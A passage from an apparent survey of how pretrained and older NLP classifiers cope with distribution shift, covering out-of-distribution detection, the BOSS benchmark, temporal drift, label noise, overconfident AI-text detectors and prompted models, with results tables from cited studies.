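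Among the older models, accuracy on SST-2 doesn't predict how well a model detects text unlike its training data. The GloVe LSTM is 2.6 points more accurate on SST-2 than the GloVe ConvNet, but its mean AUROC is 12 points lower. Among the transformers, BERT Large scores almost the same as BERT Base (88.4% against 88.1%), while DistilBERT drops to 83.1%, so distillation lowers detection performance more than it lowered accuracy on most of the tests.

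### Why a word counter can be most confident on foreign text

An AUROC of 17% means that the bag-of-words model usually ranks newsgroup posts and film reviews in the wrong order. In 83% of pairs of one post and one review, it is more confident about the post.

Length is a likely reason. A model that adds up evidence word by word can reach near certainty on a long text even if no word is relevant to the task. Suppose each word moves the log-odds of "positive" by 0.3, up or down at random. After *n* words, the typical distance from zero is 0.3√*n*. That is 1.3 for a 20-word excerpt, or a confidence of 79%, and 6 for a 400-word post, or 99.8%. The captions fit this explanation, because they are short and the model does best on them. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the model's AUROC is slightly higher on RTE than on SNLI, even though RTE pairs are usually longer.

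Reversing the score would raise the result on newsgroups from 17% to 83% but lower the result on captions from 77% to 23%. Choosing the right direction would require examples of the unfamiliar text.

Length can mislead other networks too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that several detectors did worse than chance when models trained on SST were tested on Yelp reviews. The suspected cause is that Yelp reviews are longer and contain more signs of sentiment, which made the models more confident and more accurate. The paper's own detector, which measures how smoothly a text's representation changes from one layer to the next, did best on this shift but poorly on texts with new labels.

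If a classifier labels restaurant reviews correctly, high confidence in those labels is appropriate. That confidence is a failure only if we expect it to reveal the source of the text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this objection more generally, arguing that uncertainty shows whether a model can choose between its known labels, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

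### Distance from the training data

A classifier's last layer reduces a representation of several hundred numbers to one probability per label, and much of what makes a text unusual can disappear in that step. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used the representation itself. Their score is the distance to the nearest class of training texts:

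d(*x*) = min_c (ψ(*x*) − **μ**_c)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (ψ(*x*) − **μ**_c)

Here ψ(*x*) is the text's vector, **μ**_c is the average vector of the training texts with label *c*, and **Σ** describes how training texts spread around the average for their label. The inverse of **Σ** gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. Suppose their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A text two units from the average in the first direction scores 2²/4 = 1, while a text two units away in the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although their ordinary distance from the average is the same.

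The researchers tested this on requests to digital assistants. CLINC150 has 150 types of request, called intents, and 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. In ROSTD, the unfamiliar inputs are mostly vague or emotional remarks. Each result averages ten runs, again with FAR95 first and AUROC second.

| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, confidence | 31.7 / 91.5 | 30.5 / 94.2 |
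| LSTM, confidence | 31.2 / 90.9 | 63.0 / 73.7 |
| ConvNet, confidence | 26.4 / 94.1 | 22.2 / 95.2 |
| ConvNet, distance | 16.4 / 95.2 | 7.6 / 98.1 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 11.6 / 97.1 | 2.2 / 99.3 |
| RoBERTa, distance | 6.8 / 98.4 | 0.5 / 99.8 |

Distance works better than confidence for both networks here. On a third dataset, SNIPS, using distance instead of confidence roughly halved RoBERTa's FAR95 but doubled the ConvNet's, so the method depends on a suitable representation.

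The bag-of-words model does far better on these requests than on the film review test. Requests are short, and specific words such as "weather" often identify the intent. An unsupported request may lack the words that would make the model confident.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa produces representations that suit the distance score. The requests for each intent form a tight cluster, and the cluster centres lie almost at right angles to one another. Familiar requests therefore vary mainly in about as many directions as there are intents, a small part of the available space. Unfamiliar requests also deviate in the remaining directions, where familiar requests vary very little, so their distance scores are large. Podolskiy and colleagues found no such clear pattern in the ConvNet or in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. They also found that distillation weakened detection by confidence but not by distance.

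Most of the remaining errors involve requests that closely resemble a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them, and RoBERTa classified "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Some errors come from the dataset's labels, which mark a question about today's weather forecast as unfamiliar even though weather is one of the 150 intents.

### New labels and new sources

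In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish two ways a text can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, the text needs a label that the classifier doesn't have, as when a user makes an unsupported request. In background shift, the labels still apply but the vocabulary is different, as when a film review classifier is given restaurant reviews. They argue that the two kinds of shift need different detectors.

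They divide a text's features into semantic ones, φ_s, which help to predict the label, and background ones, φ_b, which don't. If the two are independent and the background has nothing to do with the label, Bayes' rule gives:

p(*y*|*x*) ∝ p(φ_s|*y*) p(φ_b) p(*y*) ∝ p(φ_s|*y*) p(*y*)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out. Even a perfect classifier's confidence therefore doesn't change when only the background changes. A language model estimates the probability of the whole text, p(*x*), which depends on both kinds of feature.

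To test this, Arora and colleagues compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the perplexity of GPT-2, which they had trained further on the familiar text. For a text of *T* words or word pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ_t log p(*x*_t | *x*_1, …, *x*_{t−1})).

If GPT-2 gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Text that is harder to predict has a higher perplexity, and dividing by *T* keeps long texts from scoring high just because they are long. The table lists the AUROC of both scores for some of the shifts, and RoBERTa's change in accuracy where the labels stay the same.

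| Familiar → unfamiliar | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics → other news topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | (new labels) |
| Four Wikipedia categories → other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | (new labels) |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| SNLI → RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
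| MultiNLI → RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

Confidence detects both sets of new labels better than perplexity does, but perplexity is better at detecting 11 of the 12 changes of source. A larger RoBERTa narrowed the gap between the two methods on the one source change where the researchers tried it, perhaps because it represents more of the background.

Arora and colleagues left out texts meant for a different task, because users usually know what a system is for. Few people would submit a premise and a hypothesis to a film review classifier. On the more realistic shifts from SST-2 to IMDb and Yelp, RoBERTa's confidence has an AUROC of 66% and 58%, far below its average of 89% on the five foreign collections in the 2020 experiment.

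Both scores often fail on constructed tests. Perplexity identifies HANS sentences almost perfectly (98.3% AUROC), probably because of their unusual templates, while confidence is close to chance (55.0%). But perplexity's AUROC is only 19.6% on MultiNLI premises with "and true is true" added five times. Repetition makes text easy to predict, so the edited premises usually have lower perplexity than the originals.

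When Arora and colleagues trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text, it separated the two with an AUROC of at least 96.7% on every change of source and 100% on the repeated phrase. The texts differ in obvious ways, but a detector without examples of the new text has no information about which differences to use.

### Is fine-tuning needed?

Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is crucial for detection. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. They computed the same kind of distance from RoBERTa Base with its original pretrained weights, using the familiar texts only to estimate the class averages and the spread.

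Their error measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. FAR95 swaps the roles of the two groups, so FPR95 and FAR95 figures aren't comparable.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | FPR95, pretrained only | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Newsgroups → IMDb | 1.2 | 20.6 |
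| IMDb → SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| Some news topics → other news topics | 93.9 | 46.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the detector is almost perfect when the source changes but almost useless when only the topic changes within one news collection. The pretrained network places each source in its own cluster, so texts from a new source are easy to recognize. Fine-tuning splits the training data's cluster into one cluster per label, and unfamiliar texts often end up between them. When new topics come from the same source, the pretrained clusters overlap, and fine-tuning is needed to separate them.

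This resolves most of the disagreement with Podolskiy and colleagues, whose unfamiliar requests usually resembled the familiar ones in style but differed in intent. The choice is harder for a developer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect.

Detecting text from a different source gets harder as fine-tuning continues. With newsgroups as the familiar source and RTE as the unfamiliar one, one model's AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise between detection and classification accuracy. Freezing the pretrained weights and training only a classification layer preserves the original clusters, but it reached 61% accuracy on the newsgroup topics, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Using a frozen copy for detection and a fine-tuned one for labels would avoid the compromise, but it would take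 about twice the compute.

### Detection with large language models

Models much larger than RoBERTa show a similar split. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that, without fine-tuning, LLaMA models of every size detected distant shifts almost perfectly, but only the 65-billion-parameter version did well on unfamiliar texts close to the training data. Fine-tuning helped considerably with these closer texts. Even the cosine of the angle between two text vectors worked well as a score. In BERT-type models, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so most texts look alike by this measure, while LLaMA's vectors are spread more evenly.

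A good representation seems to matter more than an elaborate detector. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) tested many detectors on text vectors from a range of language models, for uses such as spam and fraud detection. The quality of the vectors largely determined the results, and deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple methods such as measuring the distance to the nearest training texts.

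*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses word probabilities instead, and compares a fine-tuned model with its own pretrained version:

log p_fine-tuned(*x*) − log p_pretrained(*x*)

A low value suggests an unfamiliar text. The second term corrects for how predictable the text is in general. In principle this should help with a phrase like "and true is true", since both models would predict the repetitions easily and much of the effect would cancel.

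Large models don't always outperform small ones. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes contradictory findings on requests to assistants, with large language models recognizing intents better than fine-tuned classifiers in some work and worse in other work. The confidence a model states in words is also a poor substitute for a score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such statements were often overconfident.

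A detector can also score well simply because the texts differ in length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) compared texts from several sources using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One published detector, adapted to the input text, separated spam from normal text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the figure fell to 53.0%. Matching by length removed most of the messages, so the two figures describe somewhat different samples, but the detector had clearly relied heavily on length. Other detectors kept most of their success on spam after matching.

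Saghir also found cases where distance ranks texts backwards. With ordinary tweets as the familiar group and hateful tweets as the unfamiliar group, a distance score had an AUROC of 44.4%. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine features, so the features contained useful information.

This happens because a group's average squared distance from the familiar centre is the squared distance of the group's own centre plus the group's variance around that centre. Suppose the familiar tweets have their centre at 0 and a variance of 1, so their average squared distance is 1. If the hateful tweets have their centre at 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, their average is 0.5² + 0.5 = 0.75. The hateful tweets are then typically closer than the familiar ones, even though their centre is further away. The same reversal occurred with toxic comments and ironic tweets. It did not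 occur in ten earlier tests, where results were clearly above chance in five and clearly below chance in none.

### Are the detected texts the ones that cause errors?

Detecting unfamiliar text almost perfectly is not always useful. Pretrained RoBERTa identifies 99.6% of SST-2 excerpts as coming from outside IMDb, but a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDb labels about 90% of those excerpts correctly. If a system abstained on all of them, a person would have to review roughly ten texts for every error avoided. Selective prediction instead abstains only when an answer is likely to be wrong, whatever the text's source.

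Across the 12 changes of source tested by Arora and colleagues, the correlation between RoBERTa's loss of accuracy and the AUROC is about 0.75 for confidence and 0.3 for perplexity. So although perplexity is better at detecting a new source, confidence better reflects whether the new source lowers accuracy. The exact values mean little, because the 12 pairs come from only six datasets, but they suggest that confidence's near-chance result on Yelp, where accuracy rose slightly, is less of a failure than it appears.

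Detectors that use a model's confidence or a text's distance from the training data can still miss shifts that lower accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models, including RoBERTa, on computer programs. A change in the programs' syntactic structure lowered accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points on one Python dataset. Under this type of shift, none of nine detectors had an average AUROC above 58.5%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar programs, the best detector caught about 11% of the changed programs.

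Those averages also cover other datasets, including one on which the same type of change slightly raised accuracy, so they don't show how detectable the shift was on the Python dataset with the largest loss. Detection was easier when models searched for code that matched a description. Changing the names and other tokens in the code made the search results much worse, and the strength of the best match between description and code identified the shift with an AUROC of 87.3%.

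Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, measured error detection directly. They trained BERT Base and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, to find the names of people, organizations and places in about 1,000 sentences from company filings, then tested them on financial news and general tweets. They measured error detection by AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct name gets higher confidence than an incorrect one.

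| Model and measure | Filings (ID) | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, F1 | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
| BERT, AUROC for errors | 92.2 | 63.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen, F1 | 37.4 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen, AUROC for errors | 80.1 | 69.0 | 72.1 |

BERT's confidence predicts its errors very well on filings but poorly on all other texts. Qwen is much less accurate on filings, but its confidence loses less of its predictive value on other texts. Qwen's figures use only the probabilities of the words in each name. The probability of the whole output predicted errors better on filings (83.9%) but fell to 62.6% on tweets, probably because most of that output is fixed formatting, which Qwen produces with near certainty regardless of the text.

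One remedy is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Kamath and colleagues did this for question answering, where the first model's raw confidence had become unreliable on new sources. The second model predicted errors better when it was given examples of text known to be unfamiliar to the first, which a developer may not have.

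Abstention also helps only if some of the model's answers are correct. When Qwen answered only the 40% of filing sentences with the highest confidence, the share containing an error fell from 34.3% to below 2%. On financial news, it fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when the model answered only a small share of the sentences. On tweets, about 95% of the sentences contained an error, and no confidence score could pick out a usefully large group of correct ones. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for such a severe shift before relying on the confidence of individual answers.

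## Where do pretrained models still lose most?

Fine-tuned transformers lose more than 50 points on some tests with legal contracts, quiz questions or deliberately misleading sentence pairs. These results come from a benchmark whose developers looked for large losses, so they are a poor guide to losses on a typical new source. Losses are smaller under ordinary changes, such as moving to the same newspaper's articles from 15 years later. Models can also make wrong predictions with high confidence. One detector of machine-written text classified most of the human-written test texts from new domains as machine-written, with almost 100% confidence.

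### How BOSS selects its tests

Yuan and colleagues built the BOSS benchmark for five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, reading comprehension and named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organizations). Each task has one large, varied training dataset and three test datasets from elsewhere. The researchers preferred test sets that came from a different source, differed in meaning from the training data, and caused a large drop in a fine-tuned model's performance.

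When these criteria conflicted, the researchers often chose datasets by how much performance dropped. The collection that includes Miller and colleagues' Reddit and Amazon questions was the reading comprehension candidate least similar to SQuAD, at 43 out of 100, but they rejected it because their model still scored 89.0 on it. They kept AdversarialQA, despite its similarity of 96, because people wrote its questions to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD.

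The paper also includes scores for the rejected candidates, which show how much the selection matters. The averages here are calculated from those scores.

| Task | ID score | Mean score on chosen sets | Mean score on rejected sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 87.2 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 76.0 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.1 | 50.8 | 75.2 |

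The mean loss on the chosen sets is about two to three times that on the rejected ones. The comparison is rough, because only one named-entity candidate was rejected, and two of the rejected inference sets have two labels instead of three, which makes guessing easier. Still, a BOSS average is taken over shifts that the researchers already knew were hard for a transformer.

### Natural and adversarial losses in BOSS

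Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-base for named entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. The paper calls this T5 model "base" in some places and "large" in others. They also fine-tuned T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. Scores are F1 for named entity recognition and reading comprehension, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Training data (ID score) | Test data | Kind of shift | OOD score | OOD score, T5-3B |
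|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (90.9) | DynaSent | Partly adversarial | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| | SemEval tweets | Natural | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| | SST film reviews | Natural | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Civil Comments (87.2) | AdvCivil | Adversarial | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| | Implicit Hate tweets | Natural | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| | ToxiGen | Synthetic | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI (89.4) | ANLI | Adversarial | 36.2 | 46.0 |
| | ContractNLI | Natural | 37.1 | 44.6 |
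| | WANLI | Synthetic | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Few-NERD, from Wikipedia (79.9) | CoNLL news | Natural | 69.1 | – |
| | E-NER legal texts | Natural | 48.0 | – |
| | WNUT social media | Natural | 45.5 | – |
| SQuAD (93.1) | AdversarialQA | Adversarial | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| | NewsQA | Natural | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| | SearchQA | Natural | 37.5 | 34.8 |

The first model in each row loses an average of 33 points on the nine natural shifts and 35 on the other six, so the adversarial sets are not the main reason for the large losses. Two of the three largest losses, on SearchQA and ContractNLI, come from natural shifts.

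ContractNLI pairs a statement with a whole contract. The contracts average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 for a MultiNLI premise, so the relevant passages may be far apart. Two models that had not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI both scored 46.29% on this set, probably by giving every pair the same label. If so, T5 fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored lower than it would have by always choosing that label.

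SearchQA combines quiz-show clues with text from Google search results. Its passages are about five times as long as SQuAD's, but length alone can't explain the loss. TriviaQA, which the researchers rejected, has slightly longer passages, and the same model scored 73.2 on it.

Some of the sentiment loss may come from a change in what the labels mean. The researchers used one-, three- and five-star Amazon reviews as negative, neutral and positive examples. A three-star review often mixes praise and complaint, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion. A classifier trained on the reviews doesn't learn that second meaning of "neutral".

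Most of these losses remain even with a larger model or with training meant to improve robustness. T5-3B gains about 10 points on ANLI but does worse than the smaller model on SearchQA. Of five robustness training methods, the best was FreeLB, which slightly changes the word vectors during training. It raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6%, but accuracy was still 36.1% on ANLI and 47.9% on DynaSent.

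BOSS includes no models fine-tuned on the new sources, so readers can't tell how much of the drop on those sources is due to harder tests. It also includes no LSTMs or bag-of-words models for comparison.

### When a better ID score lowers the OOD score

Yuan and colleagues also examined how OOD scores change as a model improves on data from its training source. They varied model size, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. They then plotted each version's OOD score against its ID score and found three patterns.

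- **A rising line.** In sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and two of the three toxicity tests, a higher ID score goes with a higher OOD score. The lines are often flatter than one point for one point, so the gap widens as the model improves.
- **A line with a bend.** In reading comprehension, OOD scores rise slowly at first and much faster once the ID score is high.
- **A V.** In inference, OOD accuracy first falls as ID accuracy rises, then recovers.

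The researchers explain the V by proposing that a model learns a shortcut before it learns the task. On this account, an untrained model guesses, and early in training it learns the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for. The shortcut raises its accuracy on MultiNLI but produces wrong answers on pairs where the overlap is misleading. With more training or greater capacity, the model relies less on the shortcut, and its accuracy rises on both MultiNLI and HANS. The bend in reading comprehension could have the same cause, except that the shortcut would be useless on new sources rather than harmful.

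This account fits Tu and colleagues' finding that accuracy on HANS keeps rising long after MultiNLI accuracy has levelled off. But Yuan and colleagues did not directly test which cues their models used at each stage.

The V is also shallow on ANLI, where it matters most. All the scores lie between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. With 3,200 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a score of 28% probably reflects misleading cues rather than chance. Yet even the best models on the recovering side hardly beat guessing. On ContractNLI, where some labels seem to be more common than others, part of the V could come from poorly trained models switching from predicting mostly one label to predicting mostly another.

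The fitted lines look tidier than the data because the researchers removed outliers by hand. The sentiment plots contain two lines, a flatter one mainly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger T5 models.

On AdvCivil, a toxicity test, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy throughout, which fits none of the three patterns. Its texts are toxic and harmless comments with added typos and distracting sentences. A model that relies more on particular words may do better on ordinary comments but lose more accuracy when those words are misspelled.

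For most developers, the falling side of the V is a reason not to stop training too early or train on too few examples. A fully trained model is normally past the turning point, and beyond that point improving the ID score helps on both sources.

### Text from another period

The text a classifier receives changes over time, even when it comes from the same source. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, measured the effect on older and pretrained models. They divided four datasets into periods, trained a model on each period and tested it on all later ones.

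In each cell of this table, the first two numbers are the F1 scores of a model trained on the oldest period and tested on the next period and the last one. The number in brackets is the last-period F1 score of a model trained on the most recent data before that period.

| Task | LSTM, random vectors | LSTM, GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sections, 1987–2004 | 59.7 → 48.0 (68.6) | 73.0 → 68.4 (78.1) | 82.7 → 74.3 (86.2) | 84.2 → 78.2 (86.6) |
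| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 41.6 → 37.7 (59.7) | 44.9 → 42.8 (64.7) | 63.1 → 65.9 (75.2) | 69.9 → 73.9 (78.9) |
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 21.8 → 10.1 (23.9) | 55.2 → 54.1 (63.0) | 64.7 → 71.7 (76.2) | 67.5 → 77.8 (80.0) |
| Restoring capital letters, 1987–2004 | 89.0 → 86.0 (88.2) | 93.8 → 93.0 (94.6) | 97.2 → 94.0 (94.6) | 97.5 → 94.4 (95.6) |

Under distribution shift, every model gets worse at assigning *New York Times* articles to sections such as sports or business. BERT loses 8.4 points and RoBERTa loses 6.0. The GloVe LSTM loses only 4.6, although it remains less accurate than both transformers. The LSTM with random vectors loses 11.7. Pretrained word vectors therefore prevented much of the decline on this task, and a pretrained encoder did not reduce it further.

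On reviews and tweets, the transformers' scores rise over time, but that doesn't mean old training data is as good as new. The 2019 tweets are easier for RoBERTa, which scores between 78 and 80 on them whichever year it trained on, and between 67 and 72 on tweets from earlier years.

The numbers in brackets correct for this because they come from the same test period. On tweets, training on the oldest data instead of the newest reduces RoBERTa's score by 2.2 points, the GloVe LSTM's by 8.9 and the random-vector LSTM's by 13.8. On reviews, the reductions are 5.0, 21.9 and 22.0 points. By this measure, pretraining makes old labels much more useful for these two tasks. On newspaper sections, RoBERTa loses slightly less than the GloVe LSTM (8.4 points against 9.7), and BERT loses more (11.9).

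New labels can help as much as a better model. A GloVe LSTM trained on recent articles reaches 78.1 on the last period, and RoBERTa trained on the oldest articles reaches 78.2. But for names in tweets, RoBERTa with the oldest labels beats the retrained LSTM by almost 15 points.

The pretraining data of BERT and RoBERTa overlaps in time with all of these test periods, so the models lost performance on newspaper articles despite some exposure to later text. Agarwal and Nenkova also pretrained the models further on unlabelled articles from the new period, but this did not improve their assignment of articles to sections. Labelling the new articles with the old model and then training on both the old and new sets helped more. For RoBERTa, this gained about 1 point on average, compared with 5.8 points from human labels.

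How quickly a classifier's performance declines over time also depends on the subject. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) trained classifiers on single years of three collections: tweets about gender equality, general tweets and Amazon book reviews. On the gender equality tweets, BERT's performance fell by more than 10% on data from five years later and by more than 15% on data from five years earlier. Performance on later book reviews stayed stable, even for reviews from more than ten years after the training year.

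Models with static word vectors declined more than the transformers, mainly on older text, but the curves had similar shapes. The model that did best on its own year generally stayed best on other years.

Part of the decline on gender equality may come from label shift. The researchers labelled the tweets automatically by hashtag, and people can start to use a hashtag differently as a debate develops.

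Alkhalifa and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no new labels:

familiarity = (words shared by both years) / (words found only in the test year)

If the vocabulary of a new year includes 6,000 words from the training year and 2,000 others, its familiarity is 6,000/2,000, or 3. Across the three collections, the correlation between familiarity and performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. These correlations are strong enough to suggest when to check a classifier, but too weak to predict its score.

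### Exam questions from other sources

On a small education dataset, pretraining raised accuracy but did not reduce the accuracy lost under a natural shift. In *BloomNet* (2021), Waheed, Goyal and colleagues sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, into six levels from recalling knowledge to evaluating an argument. They trained and tested models on 600 questions, then applied them to 141 questions from other websites and publications. Their own model, BloomNet, combines RoBERTa with information about grammar and names.

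| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.5 | 47.1 | 11.4 | 20% |
| ConvNet | 60.7 | 49.8 | 10.9 | 18% |
| Self-attention, not pretrained | 70.2 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 21% |
| Random forest on word counts | 70.7 | 62.1 | 8.5 | 12% |
| RoBERTa | 82.0 | 68.7 | 13.4 | 16% |
| BloomNet | 87.5 | 70.4 | 17.1 | 20% |

Waheed and colleagues report a drop of about 20% for all the pretrained models and a similar drop for the others. That figure fits BloomNet and the LSTM if we read it as a share of the in-distribution score. RoBERTa lost less, dropping 13.4 points, or 16%.

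The random forest, which combines many decision trees based on weighted word counts, lost the least among these models. RoBERTa's lead over it shrank from 11.3 points on familiar questions to 6.5 on new ones. Verbs such as "list" or "compare" may reveal much of the answer in any source, which would help a model based on word counts.

The second test set is too small to rank the losses. With 141 questions, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 4 points.

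### Detectors that are certain and wrong

Detecting machine-written text is a harder test of a model's confidence than most tasks, because a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a collection that includes news summaries, stories and restaurant reviews, then tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The same language models wrote the machine texts used in training and testing, so the shift was mainly in topic and genre.

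The detector gave 99.4% of the new texts a probability of either at most 5% or at least 95% of being machine-written. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were correct. Almost all the errors were on human texts, because it gave 60.4% of them a probability of at least 95%.

This failure doesn't show up in AUROC, a common summary measure. The detector's average AUROC on the new domains was 93.4%, because it usually gave machine texts even higher scores than human ones. But a teacher also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide. A teacher who used the usual cut-off of 50% would falsely accuse most of the human writers.

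When the researchers set a separate threshold for each new domain, so that the detector flagged only 1% of human texts, it caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% in familiar domains. The results ranged from 27.4% on one set of news summaries to 86.6% on posts from a debate forum. Setting such a threshold requires human texts from the new domain, which a user may not have.

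The researchers adapted a second detector with twenty labelled texts from each new domain, ten human and ten machine. Combining its scores with those of the original detector raised the share of machine texts caught to 69.0% at the same false alarm rate. These tests show that a fine-tuned transformer's confidence can be useless as a warning, despite the better detection results for film reviews and requests to assistants. The tests didn't include an older classifier, so they don't show whether an LSTM would have been less certain.

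### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise is a different kind of stress, because the texts stay the same but some training labels are wrong. Mishra and colleagues conclude from their film review experiment that older models are more robust to it, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests.

The summary's 80.4% accuracy for transformers with 30% of the labels flipped is BERT Base's score, not an average. BERT Base was the best of three transformers in one of the paper's two detailed sets of results. The other set contains much higher scores for the two larger models. Each cell shows accuracy with correct labels, then with 30% flipped.

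| Model | First set of results | Second set, used in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 91.4 → 80.4 | 91.4 → 80.4 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 → 88.0 | 92.7 → 72.5 |
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9 → 88.7 | 94.3 → 69.8 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 86.3 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 82.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.9 → 81.7 | 85.7 → 81.3 |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8 → 80.5 | 79.0 → 75.4 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 90.8 → 72.9 | 84.2 → 67.8 |
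| Bag of words | 85.6 → 64.7 | 82.0 → 62.4 |

The paper doesn't explain the disagreement. The first set lists "maximum" accuracies, so it may contain each model's better result from IMDb and SST-2, but that is a guess.

Both sets support the claim that LSTMs lose little accuracy when 30% of the labels are wrong. They don't support a general advantage for older models, since the ConvNet and the bag-of-words model lose between 16 and 21 points. After the labels are flipped, the two larger transformers are the most accurate models in the first set but fall well below the LSTMs in the second.

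Two conditions in the experiment are unintentionally equivalent, and comparing them suggests unstable training. With two labels, flipping 70% of them is the same as flipping 30% and swapping the label names, so a model should do about equally well in both conditions after accounting for the swap. In the first set of results, BERT Large scores 88.0% and 89.4%, but RoBERTa drops from 88.7% to 50.9%, which is no better than guessing. Something probably went wrong in that run, and the paper reports no repeated runs that could show how often this happens.

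Training accuracy indicates which models memorized the wrong labels. On IMDb with 30% of the training labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy was 22.8 points lower on the corrupted training set than on the clean test set. A model that had learned the real task with 88.7% accuracy would match the corrupted training set's labels in 0.887 × 0.7 + 0.113 × 0.3 ≈ 65.5% of cases, a drop of about 23 points. RoBERTa's result is almost exactly what we would expect if it had ignored the noise. The GloVe ConvNet's accuracy was 22.6 points higher on the corrupted training set than on the clean test set, so it had memorized many of the wrong labels.

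Random flips are also simpler than real labelling mistakes. People tend to disagree about ambiguous texts, and a misunderstood instruction can produce the same error many times. Models can't average out these patterned errors as easily as random ones, and these experiments don't test whether pretrained or from-scratch models would handle them better.

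## Do prompted large language models avoid the losses of fine-tuned ones?

Large prompted models avoid much of the loss that fine-tuned encoders show on a new dataset. In recent tests on emotions and hate speech, the prompted models scored roughly 8 to 20 points higher than encoders trained on a different dataset for the same task. But an encoder trained on enough labelled text from the new source does about as well, and small prompted models often have no advantage.

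### What a prompt leaves out

A developer prompts a model by describing the task in words, for instance by asking whether a review is positive or negative. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. In-context learning adds a few to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

A model that never trains on a task's dataset can't learn shortcuts from it, such as the link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI. This is the main reason to expect prompting to hold up better on new sources.

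The drawback of skipping fine-tuning is that training examples also show a model how a dataset's annotators use the labels. Annotators may count a lukewarm review as neutral or as negative, and a short instruction rarely settles such cases. Examples in the prompt can help, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that misleading or overly narrow examples can also strengthen the wrong cue.

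### 350 question answering models

In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in models of 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They adapted most of the models with SQuAD's training questions, then tested all of them on SQuAD and 15 other question answering datasets. These included datasets built from news articles, film plots, school textbooks and medical papers, as well as the four that Miller's group collected.

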